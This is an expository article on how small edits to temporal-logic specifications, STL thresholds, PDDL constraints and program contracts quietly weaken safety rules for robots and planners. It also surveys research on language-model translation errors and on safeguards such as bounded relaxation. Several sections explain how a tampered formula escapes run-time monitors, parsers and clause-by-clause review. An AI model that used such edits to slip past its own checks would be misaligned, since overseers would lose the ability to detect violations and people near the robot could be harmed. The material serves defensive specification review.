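Suppose a cabinet with live electrical parts has the rule "the door stays locked until the power is off". With l for "locked" and o for "power off", a direct translation is l U o. This formula requires the door to be locked in every state before the power goes off, and it also requires the power to go off at some point.

The weak form of "until", written W, drops the second demand. l W o is true if l U o is true or if the door stays locked forever. F o does the opposite and keeps only the promise that the power will go off. The original is equivalent to the two weaker formulas joined by "and":

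l U o = (l W o) ∧ F o

Replacing U with W in l U o keeps the safety requirement that l holds as long as o has not yet held, but drops the liveness requirement that o eventually holds. Shortening l U o to F o keeps only the liveness requirement.

| Trace | l U o | l W o | F o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked throughout, power off from state 5 | true | true | true |
| Locked throughout, power never off | false | true | false |
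| Unlocked from state 2, power off from state 5 | false | false | true |

If the rule exists to protect people from electric shock, F o is the dangerous edit, because it allows someone to open the door in state 2 and reach into a live cabinet. A monitor can never return "false" for F o, whereas for l U o or l W o it returns "false" in state 2. The change to W matters when switching off the power is itself the precaution, as it would be if the equipment were overheating. A planner that minimises steps has no reason to switch off the power if l W o accepts a plan without that step. A monitor can't detect the omission even with the original formula because, as Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) note in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, a run in which only the left side of "until" has held so far can still satisfy or violate the formula.

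Exchanging the two sides of l U o produces o U l. Neither formula implies the other. If the cabinet starts locked, o U l is already true in state 0 and places no restriction on later states, so it doesn't prevent someone from opening the door in state 1 with the power on.

Even the unedited formula, l U o, covers only the period before the power first goes off. It remains true if someone restores the power in state 8 while the door is open. G(l ∨ o) covers every moment by requiring the door to be locked or the power to be off in each state. Replacing G(l ∨ o) with l W o weakens the specification, although the English sentence could describe either formula.

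### Moving a bracket

The robot's rule about people, G(h → X s), has brackets around the whole "if" statement, so the rule applies at every moment. Deleting them leaves G h → X s. In most grammars a one-place operator such as G applies to as little as possible, and a parser therefore reads the new string as:

(G h) → X s

The edited clause requires the robot to be stopped in state 1 only if a human is near at every moment of the run. A single moment with no human nearby makes the condition false and the clause true. Suppose nobody is near in state 0, a person walks up in state 1 and stays, and the robot never stops. A monitor would detect a violation of the original clause at state 2, but the edited clause is true from the start.

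Keeping the brackets and changing G to F gives F(h → X s), which requires only one moment at which either no human is near or the robot is stopped at the next step. This is even weaker than (G h) → X s. Suppose a person stands beside the robot from state 0 onwards and the robot first stops in state 50. Then F(h → X s) is true, but (G h) → X s is false because the robot was moving in state 1.

Both edits turn the clause into a liveness property, since a later moment without a human would satisfy either version. If a human is near only in state 4 of the detour, either edit lets the planner send the robot past without pausing. If the human stays near from then on, the original clause rules out any plan along the detour, but both edited versions still allow one, so an automatic repair program could choose either edit.

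Moving a closing bracket can also change when a ban begins. The robot's first two clauses, F d ∧ G ¬z, require it to deliver the parcel and always stay out of the zone. Extending the scope of F gives:

F(d ∧ G ¬z)

Now the robot must stay out of the zone only from some moment when the parcel is at its destination. The short route crosses the zone in states 3 and 4 and delivers in state 6, so the formula accepts it. Because the edit keeps every proposition and operator of the original, a check for missing words or symbols would find nothing.

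When plans are finite, even moving a negation past "next" can change which plans a rule accepts. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) notes that ¬X φ and X ¬φ are equivalent on infinite traces but not on finite ones. If m means "moving", the robot's rule could be G(h → X ¬m) or G(h → ¬X m). The last state has no next step, so X ¬m is false there and ¬X m is true. A plan that ends with a human near therefore violates G(h → X ¬m) but can satisfy G(h → ¬X m).

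### From "next" to "eventually"

G(h → X s) gives the robot one step to stop. Replacing X with F gives G(h → F s), which requires the robot to stop either when a human is near or at any later point, with no deadline. If a human is near only in state 4 of the detour, the robot can drive past and satisfy the clause by parking at its destination in state 10. On finite traces, any plan that ends with the robot stopped satisfies the edited clause, no matter how many people the robot passes on the way.

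The clause also becomes useless to a monitor. Amjad and colleagues use a formula of the same shape, G(r → F a), which says that every request must eventually get an acknowledgement. After any finite run, endless requests without an acknowledgement would make the formula false and endless acknowledgements would make it true, so they conclude that no run-time monitor is useful for this property. A monitor can at least return "true" for F ¬z, but for G(h → F s) it stays at "?" forever. It could wait for the run to finish and then apply the finite-trace conditions, but by then the robot has already passed the person.

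### Where English leaves the operator open

Each of these edits corresponds to a choice that a translator has to make anyway, because ordinary English often leaves it open. Requirements from two spacecraft control systems provide several examples. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) used them in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* to test Req2LTL, a tool in which a language model breaks a sentence into a tree of time expressions, connectives and propositions, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. When they prompted GPT-4o to translate the requirements directly, it found nearly all the propositions but got fewer than half of the formulas right, so most of the difficulty lay in combining the propositions into formulas.

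One requirement says that in a certain navigation mode, the output "will be set" to one of four computations. GPT-4o's formula requires the output to equal one of the four values at every moment in that mode. The experts' formula puts F before each value, because the system may need time to choose. GPT-4o's formula is too strong, so correcting it weakens it. The correct formula has the same shape as G(r → F a), so no monitor can determine whether a run satisfies it. Because a correct formula can have an F in the consequence of a rule, a reviewer has to know whether the system is allowed a delay before treating the F as evidence of tampering.

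Req2LTL made the opposite mistake on a requirement to start adjusting the heading "as soon as possible" after a command and "ultimately" reduce the deviation to less than 2 degrees. It used F for both:

G(command → (F adjusting ∧ F small deviation))

F fits "ultimately", but Ma and colleagues say that "as soon as possible" should have been X, the next time point. As translated, the craft could ignore the command for an hour and still comply. An engineer corrected the formula by changing one node in the tree, and an attacker could undo the correction just as easily. (X is also an interpretation, since "as soon as possible" might mean three time steps on a busy processor.)

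"Unless" can mean "except when" or "until". Another requirement is that while two inertial navigation modules are active, the system must use a weighted average of their angles, unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. Let D mean that both modules are active, a that the system uses the average, and e that either exception holds. GPT-4o produced the first formula below, and the experts wrote the second.

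G((D ∧ ¬e) → a)

G(D → (a U e))

GPT-4o's formula is weaker. Whenever D holds and e does not, a U e requires a at that moment, so any trace that satisfies the experts' formula also satisfies GPT-4o's. The two differ if D stops holding before either exception occurs. The experts' formula requires the averaging to continue until an exception occurs, whereas GPT-4o's allows it to stop immediately. The experts' formula also requires that an exception eventually occur, so it is false if the two modules work perfectly forever and the GPS signal never returns, even if the system never stops averaging. "Unless" does not imply that an exception will occur, so a W e arguably fits the sentence better than the experts' a U e.

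"Until" has the same ambiguity. Ma and colleagues list common benchmark examples in which "it must remain red until it turns yellow" becomes a formula with U, which requires yellow to occur eventually. In the example where the event may never happen, the English sentence needs the extra words "or always c holds", and its formula is (c U a) ∨ G c, the definition of weak "until".

The position of "always" determines how much of the rule G covers. "The robot must always stop if a person is near" puts the whole rule under G, but "if a person is always near, the robot must stop" puts only the condition there, as in (G h) → X s. Req2LTL reduces the risk of misplacing G by putting it at the root of the tree, above the "if", when the sentence names a mode or has no time expression for the whole rule. This settles the scope of G but doesn't help with the choice between X and F lower in the tree.

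A phrase such as "while avoiding A" can attach to the whole task or only to its last part, as in the earlier instruction to reach B or C. Fushimi and colleagues measured which attachment a standard grammar parser scores higher in five ambiguous instructions that end with this phrase. Their method keeps up to 40 parses of each sentence, translates them into STL and adds up the scores of parses that give the same formula.

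| Task before "while avoiding A" | When the top-scoring formula forbids A | Share of top formula | Share of formulas that forbid A for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or C, both within 10 s | only on a trip to C | 67.7% | 32.3% |
| B within 10 s or C within 15 s | only on a trip to C | 86.3% | 13.7% |
| B, then C | only after reaching B | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| B, then C, then D | only after reaching C | 93.4% | 0.6% |
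| B, then C or D | only after reaching B | 50.0% | 1.5% |

In every case, the top-scoring formula lets the robot cross A during part of the task. A translator that kept only the top-scoring parse would choose a weak reading each time, even without an attacker. The scores measure how plausible the grammar is, not how dangerous the reading is. Five hand-picked sentences cannot show how often this happens in practice, but they show that the most natural parse can differ from the safest one.

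ChatGPT, which Fushimi and colleagues asked to list every valid reading of the same sentences, recovered 11 of the 14. It missed both readings of the instruction to reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15. One of its formulas was:

F[0,10](B ∧ F[0,15](C ∧ G[0,15] ¬A))

Here the ban on A is inside the step that reaches C, so its 15 seconds begin when the robot arrives at C. The robot can cross A on the way to B and again between B and C. For the instruction with a choice between C and D, another formula started the ban at the beginning of the run but ended it after 15 seconds. Reaching B and then C can take 25 seconds, so the robot can cross A during the last 10. Fushimi and colleagues caution that these results depend on the prompt.

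## Changing time limits and thresholds

An edit can leave every operator in place and change only a number. Apart from the zeros at which its time windows start, the robot's STL specification contains six numbers:

G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5) ∧ G[0,60](dist < 1.5 → F[0,2](speed ≤ 0.1))

Changing any one of the six numbers can weaken the specification. Four of them must be lowered to weaken it, and the other two must be raised.

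| Number | Weakening edit | What the robot may now do |
|---|---|---|
| 60, first clause | 60 → 6 | touch a person at any time after second 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.05 | pass 5 centimetres from a person |
| 60, second clause | 60 → 6 | ignore the stopping rule after second 6 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 → 0.6 | keep its speed until a person is 60 centimetres away |
| 2 | 2 → 20 | drive on for 20 seconds before it slows down |
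| 0.1 | 0.1 → 1 | pass people at 1 metre per second |

### Longer and shorter windows

The clause F[0,2](speed ≤ 0.1) requires the robot's speed to be at most 0.1 at some point within two seconds. Changing the interval to [0,20] extends the limit to 20 seconds. Every trace that satisfies the old clause also satisfies the new one, because a slow moment in the first two seconds still counts. A robot that drives past somebody at 1 metre per second and stops 12 seconds later satisfies only the new clause.

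Shortening the time window weakens an "always" requirement, because the condition must hold at every moment in the window. For example, changing G[0,60] to G[0,6] removes the requirement for the last 54 seconds.

Both directions reverse in a negative position, such as the condition of an implication. Suppose a robot that predicts people's movements has the rule G[0,60](F[0,5](dist < 1.5) → speed ≤ 0.5), which requires it to slow down if somebody will come close within five seconds. Shortening the window in the condition to F[0,1] weakens the rule, because the robot can then keep its speed until one second before the encounter.

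Sliding a window without changing its length usually gives an incomparable formula, meaning that neither version implies the other. If F[0,2] becomes F[10,12], a robot that slows down only in the first two seconds now violates the rule, and one that drives past and slows down 11 seconds later complies. Comparing only the window lengths would not reveal the change.

A longer "eventually" window also delays the alarm. With F[0,20], the specification's horizon grows from 62 seconds to 80. If somebody steps close at second 45 and the robot never slows down, the deadline for slowing down is second 65, five seconds after the run has ended. The monitor that Deshmukh and colleagues describe would leave the verdict undecided.

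Two papers disagree about whether a later deadline always weakens an "until" formula, φ U[a,b] ψ. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, leave the window of "until" out of their rules for weakening. They argue that a later deadline makes the formula easier to satisfy by letting ψ come later, but harder to satisfy by requiring φ to hold for longer. Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, prove that a later deadline always weakens the formula. If the original formula is true, ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds up to then. That moment is also in the longer window, so the new formula is true without φ holding any longer. The need for φ to hold longer arises only on traces that the original formula rejected.

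The effect of changing the start of the window depends on how a tool defines "until". Andrew and colleagues use metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time windows to the operators of LTL. Their definition requires φ only from the start of the window onwards, so changing φ U[5,10] ψ to φ U[3,10] ψ adds moments at which φ must hold. If φ fails at moment 3 but holds from moment 5, and ψ first holds at moment 7, the trace satisfies only the old formula. Under the more common definition, φ must hold from the present moment whatever the window, so an earlier start can only weaken the formula.

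### A better score for the same run

Lowering a threshold can make a predicate easier or harder to satisfy. Lowering the 0.5 in dist ≥ 0.5 makes the predicate true more often, and it stands in a positive position, so the clause becomes weaker. Lowering the 1.5 in dist < 1.5 makes that predicate true less often. But it is the condition of an "if", so the stopping rule applies at fewer moments and the clause becomes weaker again. (At 0.5 or below, the condition could never hold on a run that obeys the first clause.)

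Weakening a rule raises its robustness score. As before, x ≥ c has robustness x(t) − c at time t, "and" and "always" take the lowest value they cover, and "eventually" takes the highest. Suppose the robot's closest approach to a person during a run is 0.2 metres. The robustness of G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5) is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, a clear violation. After the edit to dist ≥ 0.05, the same run scores 0.2 − 0.05 = +0.15, a pass with a margin three times the new required distance.

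The improvement of 0.45 is the difference between the two thresholds. Lowering c raises x(t) − c by the same amount at every time t, so it raises the minimum by that amount on every run. The improvement therefore gives no information about how the robot behaved.

When an edit changes the time window, the improvement in robustness depends on the run. In an example from Chu and colleagues, a drone must stay above 5 metres from second 0 to second 2, and it flies at 6.0, 3.0 and 5.5 metres at seconds 0, 1 and 2. The robustness is 3.0 − 5 = −2.0. Shortening the window to [0,1] doesn't change the robustness, because the window still includes the low reading. Shortening it to [0,0] leaves only the first reading, and the robustness rises to +1.0.

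### What an optimiser does with the extra room

A planner that maximises robustness doesn't necessarily change its plan when a threshold drops. If the distance clause were the whole specification, lowering its threshold would add 0.45 to the score of every plan, so the same plan would still score highest. The edit can change the choice of plan when another clause competes with the one it relaxes.

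Suppose the robot must also come within 1 metre of its drop-off point during the run, and let gap be the distance it still has to go:

G[0,60](dist ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,60](gap ≤ 1)

The planner has two candidate paths. One stays far from the person and only just gets near enough to the drop-off point in time. The other passes close to the person.

| Plan | Closest approach | Smallest gap | Robustness at 0.5 | Robustness at 0.05 |
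|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 0.8 m | 0.9 m | min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1 | min(0.75, 0.1) = 0.1 |
| Narrow pass | 0.2 m | 0.4 m | min(−0.3, 0.6) = −0.3 | min(0.15, 0.6) = 0.15 |

Editing the threshold switches the planner from the wide pass to the narrow one. The score of an "and" formula is the smaller of its clauses' values, and after the edit the distance clause no longer limits the narrow plan's score.

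Other planners treat the formula as a constraint and optimise something else, such as time or energy. Many of them use mixed-integer linear programming, a method for optimising under linear inequalities when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, show the standard encoding. Each predicate p(x) ≥ 0 gets a variable z at each time step t, whose value is 0 or 1, and two inequalities tie it to the signal:

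p(xₜ) ≥ M(zₜ − 1) and p(xₜ) ≤ M zₜ − ε

M is a very large number and ε is a very small one. The first inequality forces the predicate to be true when zₜ is 1, and the second forces it to be false when zₜ is 0. G[0,60] requires zₜ = 1 at all 61 one-second steps, while G[0,6] requires it at only 7 and leaves the other 54 unconstrained. An optimizing planner will pass close to people at any of those 54 steps where doing so saves time or energy.

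### Wrong units and misplaced intervals

Thresholds can also be wrong by accident, as when a misplaced decimal point turns the 1.5 in the stopping rule into 0.15. Suppose the robot passes somebody at 0.2 metres without ever dropping below 1 metre per second. With the original threshold, the robustness of the implication is max(0.2 − 1.5, 0.1 − 1) = −0.9. With the wrong threshold, it is max(0.2 − 0.15, 0.1 − 1) = +0.05, so a serious violation is evaluated as a narrow pass.

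A formula can also be right in one unit and wrong in another. If the software that supplies dist reports feet, dist ≥ 0.5 allows the robot within about 15 centimetres of people, even though the formula is unchanged. Time units can cause the same problem. Andrew and colleagues translate "within 12 milliseconds" as a window of 12 states, assuming that each state lasts one millisecond. If each state lasted 10 milliseconds, the same window would allow 120 milliseconds.

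Whether a mistake in time units is dangerous depends on the temporal operator. One requirement in their collection says that a lung ventilator must stay on for 120 minutes after a power failure, which becomes "always" over the window [1,120]. In a tool that counts seconds, that window would cover only two minutes. The same mistake in "the lift arrives within 2 minutes", an "eventually" requirement, would give the lift only two seconds, which makes the rule stricter. Engineers would probably find the lift error quickly because the lift would break the rule on nearly every call, whereas the ventilator error would produce no alarm.

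An interval can also end up on the wrong operator. Exchanging the 60 and the 2 in the robot's stopping rule gives:

G[0,2](dist < 1.5 → F[0,60](speed ≤ 0.1))

Swapping the two time limits weakens the rule in two ways. The rule now covers only the first two seconds, and it gives the robot a minute to slow down. The formula keeps the same operators, numbers and 62-second horizon.

### Numerical errors in translation

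Language models have to do arithmetic when a requirement and its formula use different units. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) give examples such as converting 30 minutes to a window of 1,800 seconds and 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. They built a benchmark of 28,880 English and Chinese requirements with STL formulas, of which 73% need at least one such calculation. They also trained a small model that passes the arithmetic to ordinary programs instead of generating the digits itself.

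Human checkers accepted 53 out of 100 English formulas from the small model, 53 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 from DeepSeek-V4. An automatic comparison with the reference formulas was much stricter and accepted only 26% of Claude Opus 4.7's formulas. It rejects harmless differences, such as "rotational_speed" where the reference has "rpm".

Ye and colleagues sorted 75 wrong formulas from GPT-5.4 by type of error, and a formula could have more than one type. Numerical or unit errors appeared in 26 of them (34.7%), but few formulas seem to have been wrong only in their numbers or predicates. On the English requirements, GPT-5.4 matched the reference completely in 22% of cases, and in 24% when the comparison ignored numbers and predicates. Most of its numerical mistakes must therefore have come with a structural mistake that a reviewer could spot, whereas a deliberate edit to one threshold would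 leave the structure correct.

The most common error, in 30 of the 75 formulas (40.0%), was an event operator that the requirement did not call for. For a requirement that applies if the current "surges past 75 amperes", the reference uses the condition current > 75, but GPT-5.4 wrote Rise(current > 75), which is true only at the moment the current crosses the threshold. This condition is stronger than the plain predicate, and strengthening the condition of an "if" weakens the rule. With Rise(dist < 1.5) in its stopping rule, the robot would have to slow down once when a person comes within range and could then speed up again beside them. If the person was already close when the run began, the rule would not apply because there would be no crossing.

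The small model made a mistake with the scope of a time window. One requirement for a 120-second antenna manoeuvre sets an upper limit of 1.2 degrees on the pitch. It also gives the antenna 15 seconds to get back below 0.5 degrees whenever the pitch goes above 0.8. The first formula is the reference and the second is the model's:

G[0,120]((pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5)))

G[0,120](pitch < 1.2) ∧ (pitch > 0.8 → F[0,15](pitch < 0.5))

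The model's formula closes the bracket too early, right after the first predicate, so the recovery rule applies only at second 0. This is a scope error like those in LTL. Suppose the pitch starts at 0, climbs to 1.0 degree by second 30 and stays there. The reference formula has robustness −0.2 because the pitch rises 0.2 degrees above the level that triggers the recovery rule and never recovers. The model's formula has robustness +0.2 because the pitch peaks 0.2 degrees below the 1.2-degree limit.

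The reference formulas also contain errors. One requirement keeps a robot arm's tool within 5 centimetres of a target point, but the reference formula allows only 0.005 metres, or 5 millimetres, in each direction. It therefore encloses a square of 1 square centimetre instead of a circle of about 79 square centimetres, which makes the rule too strict. An automatic test that used this reference would mark a correct translation as wrong, and a test for weakening would report it as a weakened rule. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked every item in the benchmark.

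The automatic comparison used by Ye and colleagues also accepts numbers that differ from the reference by up to 0.1. This appears to be an absolute difference, in which case speed ≤ 0.2 counts as a match for speed ≤ 0.1, even though it lets the robot pass people twice as fast. That tolerance may do little harm in a benchmark with thresholds such as 3,048 metres, but a safety check would need a separate tolerance for each signal. Ye and colleagues consider the translations too unreliable for safety-critical systems without expert review.

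### Relaxing a requirement on purpose

Engineers make the same edits deliberately when a system can't meet its original requirement. In one of the case studies by Chu and colleagues, a surveillance drone has to keep its distance from another drone that chases it, and the minimum distance is allowed to drop from 10 to 2. In the other, a drone carrying a donor organ must land when its battery falls below 40%, and that threshold is allowed to drop to 20%. The first edit has the same form as changing dist ≥ 0.5 to dist ≥ 0.05. The second lowers a number in the condition of an "if", like the edit to the 1.5 in the robot's stopping rule. The formulas alone would not show which edits an engineer had approved, so that information has to come from the surrounding context.

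One safeguard is to limit in advance how far a requirement can be relaxed. Chu and colleagues write this limit into the formula, using an extension of STL called weakSTL. Each predicate has a maximum change for its threshold, and each "always" and "eventually" has one for each end of its time window. If a drone must fly above 5 metres and the limit is 3, the formula covers every requirement from "above 5 metres" down to "above 2 metres". When two functions of the drone give conflicting commands, a solver looks for the smallest relaxation that lets the drone meet both requirements. The operator can also set the limit to zero, as in the organ-delivery study for the requirement to arrive on time.

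Parametric STL replaces the numbers in a formula with parameters, as in G[0,60](dist ≥ c). The formula's validity domain for a given run is the set of parameter values for which the run satisfies it. For the run with a closest approach of 0.2 metres, that is every c up to 0.2. Chu and Garlan (2024), in *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation*, restrict the domain to values between an "optimal" requirement and a "minimal" one, below which the behaviour is unacceptable. If the robot's operator had set the minimum at 0.4 metres, this run would violate the formula for every permitted value of c. A fixed range like this can also be used to check formulas from a translator.

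Limiting how far a formula can be relaxed does not guarantee that the system stays within that limit. If Chu and colleagues' solver finds no solution within the limits, the drone carries out one of the conflicting commands. In the worst surveillance run, the robustness of the map-boundary rule fell to −22.26, well below even the relaxed requirement. It fell further, to −46.26, when one function had fixed priority over the other. Chu and colleagues advise against using their method for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small degradation is unacceptable. The robot's half-metre rule arguably belongs in that group.

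The second safeguard is to measure how much a requirement has changed. Both papers subtract a run's robustness under the old formula from its robustness under the new one. For the robot's run, this gives 0.15 − (−0.3) = 0.45. Someone who has only the edited formula can calculate the +0.15 but not the change.

How well a relaxed system appears to perform also depends on which requirements it is scored against. Chu and colleagues scored their drones against the original requirements, while Chu and Garlan scored an underwater vehicle against the minimal ones, reasoning that a function is no longer useful below that level. In their worked example, a thrust that dips to 80 newtons falls 20 short of the original requirement but exceeds a relaxed one by 10. A score against the minimal requirement shows how close the vehicle is to being useless, but it can hide a violation of the original requirement.

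Buyukkocak and Aksaray measure changes to the time windows and keep the thresholds fixed. Their score runs from 0 for no change to 1 for a change beyond the user's tolerance, at which point the clause disappears. In their case study, a robot had to visit region A between seconds 32 and 42 and region B between 77 and 87, and stay in region C from 47 to 67. No path met all three requirements. The planner moved the start of A's window to 28, the end of B's to 89 and the start of C's to 53. Counted in one-second steps, these changes are 4/11, 2/11 and 6/21 of the windows, and their average is the reported score of 0.277.

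Even at the highest tolerance, this method never lets either end of an "always" window move by more than half the window's length, so changing G[0,60] to G[0,6] would count as removing the clause. But the average score can hide a removal. In another example, the planner drops an "always" clause, meets the other two on time and scores 0.33, only slightly worse than when it kept all three. The method also outputs the amount for each clause, which is the better figure for judging safety.

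A legitimate relaxation also has a reason that engineers can record and review. In Chu and Garlan's work, the reason is a named event, such as a failed thruster or murky water. Their underwater vehicle normally has 5 seconds to regain sight of the pipeline it is inspecting, but it may have up to 15 in poor visibility. When visibility improves, another event triggers a search for a stronger requirement. A silent edit from F[0,5] to F[0,15] has no event to explain the change and nothing to reverse it.

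Andrew and colleagues change a time window in response to a counterexample. Their algorithm takes a model of a degraded system and a requirement that the system no longer meets. It uses a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations, to find a run that breaks the requirement. It then widens or shortens one chosen window just enough for that run to pass and checks the model again. It stops when the model meets the requirement or when no change to the end of that window can help.

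The algorithm was tested on a model of a foraging robot that was supposed to return to rest within 3 steps. At first no window was long enough, because the robot could search for food forever, which revealed that the model was missing a battery. After a battery was added, the algorithm extended the window from 3 steps to 20 in four rounds. It proves that 20 is the smallest number that works, but it has no limit like the one weakSTL sets, so an engineer must decide whether 20 steps is acceptable.

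Andrew and colleagues checked 419 real requirements from eight sets, including a ventilator, a drone and aircraft systems, for time windows that they could relax in this way. Their table lists 124 requirements with such a window and their text gives 127, which is about 30% either way. According to the text, 116 become weaker when the window grows and 11 when it shrinks. A reviewer who assumes from the majority that a longer window is always weaker would misjudge those 11.

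The ventilator's 120 minutes is one of those 11. If a degraded ventilator can guarantee only 90 minutes, the relaxed rule has the window [1,90]. Regulations require the original 120 minutes, so Andrew and colleagues consider it critical to know exactly how far the machine falls short.

An attacker would have more places to edit than this count includes. It omits thresholds, and it also omits "always" rules without a time window, for which Andrew and colleagues consider this kind of relaxation inappropriate. MTL's grammar would still accept a window on such a rule, and adding [0,6] would end the rule's protection after six time units.

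## Leaving out a clause

Deleting a whole clause is the simplest way to weaken a specification. Any trace that satisfies A ∧ B also satisfies A alone, so taking a clause out of the top-level "and" never forbids anything new. Without G ¬z, the robot's LTL specification is:

F d ∧ G(h → X s)

The short route satisfies both clauses, so the planner now returns it and sends the robot through the exclusion zone.

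Deleting a clause has the same effect as replacing it with "true", so it lets in every trace that any other edit to that clause could let in. Changing G ¬z to F ¬z does just as much damage here, but it leaves an odd clause that a careful reader might question. After a deletion, the two remaining clauses correctly translate two of the operator's instructions, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find no mistake. To find the gap, the reviewer has to start from the written instructions and look for the clause that matches each one. A parser won't detect the deletion, because the shorter conjunction is still grammatical.

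In this example, a program could detect the deletion by comparing the formula's propositions with those in the text, because no other clause mentions z. This check fails if another clause also uses z. For instance, the operator might also want the robot to sound a beeper (b) whenever it is in the zone, which adds the clause G(z → b). The formula would then still contain every proposition after G ¬z is deleted.

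In STL, deleting a clause from an "and" can only raise a run's robustness or leave it unchanged, because "and" takes the smallest value among its clauses. On the run in which the robot came within 0.2 metres of a person, the distance clause scored −0.3. If the stopping rule scores 0.06 on that run, deleting the distance clause changes the result from a violation to a pass with robustness 0.06.

Leaving out only part of a clause can weaken or strengthen it. If the robot must stop (s) for humans (h) and forklifts (k), its rule is G((h ∨ k) → X s), and dropping k weakens it. If the rule applies only when a human is near and the robot is carrying a load (c), it becomes G((h ∧ c) → X s), and dropping c makes it stricter.

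### Swapping "and" for "or"

The robot's specification contains two top-level "and"s. In most grammars ∧ binds more tightly than ∨, so replacing one "and" with "or" also changes how the clauses group. For each version, the table gives the plan with the fewest steps when no human is nearby.

| Edited specification, with its grouping | Plan returned |
|---|---|
| F d ∨ (G ¬z ∧ G(h → X s)) | stand still |
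| (F d ∧ G ¬z) ∨ G(h → X s) | stand still |
| F d ∨ G ¬z ∨ G(h → X s) | stand still |
| F d ∧ (G ¬z ∨ G(h → X s)) | short route |

A robot that never moves satisfies both safety clauses in zero steps, and the top three versions require nothing more. The operator would soon notice the undelivered parcel. The bottom version, which needs an extra pair of brackets, is the dangerous one. It still requires delivery but lets the robot obey only one of its two safety rules. If a human is near in state 4 of the short route, the robot can pause for one step inside the exclusion zone and deliver in state 7.

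The top version becomes dangerous when a monitor checks the formula while other software controls the robot. The monitor can never report a violation of F d, so it can never return "false" for the whole formula. The one changed symbol therefore stops it from reporting violations of either safety rule.

The same swap can happen inside a clause, and English wording makes it more likely. "Never enter the loading bay or the workshop" means G ¬(b ∨ w), where b is the bay and w is the workshop. This is equivalent to G(¬b ∧ ¬w). A translator who keeps the word "or" and negates each place separately writes G(¬b ∨ ¬w). That formula forbids only being in both places at once, so if they are separate rooms, no run can violate it.

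### Missing goals and constraints in PDDL

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning problem in two files: a domain file with the available actions, and a problem file with the objects, the initial state and the goal. The goal is a condition on the final state, usually several facts joined by "and". If a robot has to deliver a parcel and leave a door locked, the goal is:

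(and (delivered parcel) (locked door))

Without the second fact, the shortest plan ends as soon as the robot delivers the parcel, and the door stays open.

A goal cannot keep the robot out of a zone on the way, because it covers only the last state. PDDL3, an extension of the language, has a separate block for such rules:

(:constraints (always (not (in-zone robot))))

A problem file without the constraints block is still a complete planning problem. Fan, Xu and colleagues (*SafeGen-LLM*, 2026) call a plan goal-reaching if its final state meets the goal, and safe if it respects every constraint in a given set. If the set is empty, every plan is safe by definition. They train language models to plan, and instruct them in the prompt to treat a problem without constraints as an ordinary goal-directed task.

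One example constraint forbids placing any block on top of a fragile one. Suppose a planner has to move a block out of the way. Putting it on the table takes one action, and so does putting it on a fragile block. If the constraint is left out, the planner may choose either, so a safe plan in a test run doesn't show that the constraint is still in the file.

To express the rule for a planner that doesn't support PDDL3, the specification writer has to add a predicate such as "restricted" and a precondition on the "move" action that lets the robot enter only unrestricted places. Leaving out that precondition has the same effect as leaving out the constraints block.

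Language models do make these omissions. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to problems about stacking blocks and searching a house for a coin. Models of the 2025 generation then had to write the problem in PDDL, PDDL3, LTL or code for a constraint solver. The constraints lowered the share of correct plans in every comparison, often by half. In some runs the models could revise their code up to three times in response to error messages, and the remaining errors were mainly errors of meaning. A missing or misused constraints block in PDDL3 and missing predicates in PDDL were among the most common. Huang and colleagues don't say how often each occurred, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop came from omission.

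They also scored the plans instead of the files, and a file without its constraint can still produce a plan that happens to satisfy it. They checked 20 samples for such cases, found none, and concluded that the problem is negligible. Twenty samples are too few for that conclusion, since finding none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

In one example, a red block stands on a blue one and the task is to reverse them. An added constraint forbids any stack of more than one block, so the correct answer is that no plan exists. If the file omits the constraint, a planner would return a four-action plan. An automatic repair program that treats "no plan" as an error to fix would count that plan as a success.

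A clause can easily go missing in their LTL set-up. One set of formulas describes the house, the actions and the goal. A separate call to the model produces the constraint formula, and a program joins it to the others with "and". If the joining step fails, the remaining formulas still describe a complete problem, so the planner searches as usual.

### An experiment with weakened program contracts

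The closest measurements of what a missing clause permits concern program contracts, not temporal logic. A contract has a precondition, which describes the inputs a program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs it may return. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (Agrawal, 2026) uses Verus, a verifier that tries to prove that a Rust program meets its contract. Removing a postcondition is much like deleting G ¬z. The verifier still works correctly, but it accepts programs that the original contract ruled out.

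Agrawal weakened the contracts of 12 small tasks from programming competitions. In five of them, the edit relaxed one clause, such as the requirement that an answer be the smallest possible, and left another meaningful condition on the output. In the other seven, it removed every condition on the output and kept only the precondition.

Language models then searched for witnesses. A witness is a program that the weak contract accepts and the task rejects, and it had to pass four tests:

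- Verus proves that it meets the weak contract.
- Verus cannot prove that it meets the restored contract.
- It compiles and runs.
- It gives a wrong answer on at least one official test case.

One task gives a year and asks for the next year whose four digits are all different. For 1987, the answer is 2013. Without the clause requiring the answer to be the smallest such year, a program that always returns 9876 satisfies the contract.

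Four models each tried every task three times, giving 144 attempts per search method, with three model calls per attempt. When the calls were independent and included no feedback, the models found a witness in 85 attempts (59.0%). When each new call included the previous program and its results from the compiler, verifier and tests, they found one in only 39 (27.1%), although the prompt still asked for a wrong program. Such feedback normally helps a model correct its mistakes, and a corrected program is no longer a witness. In a control condition, the later calls included the previous program but left the results blank, and the models found a witness in 71 attempts (49.3%). The content of the feedback therefore accounts for most of the gap between the first two methods.

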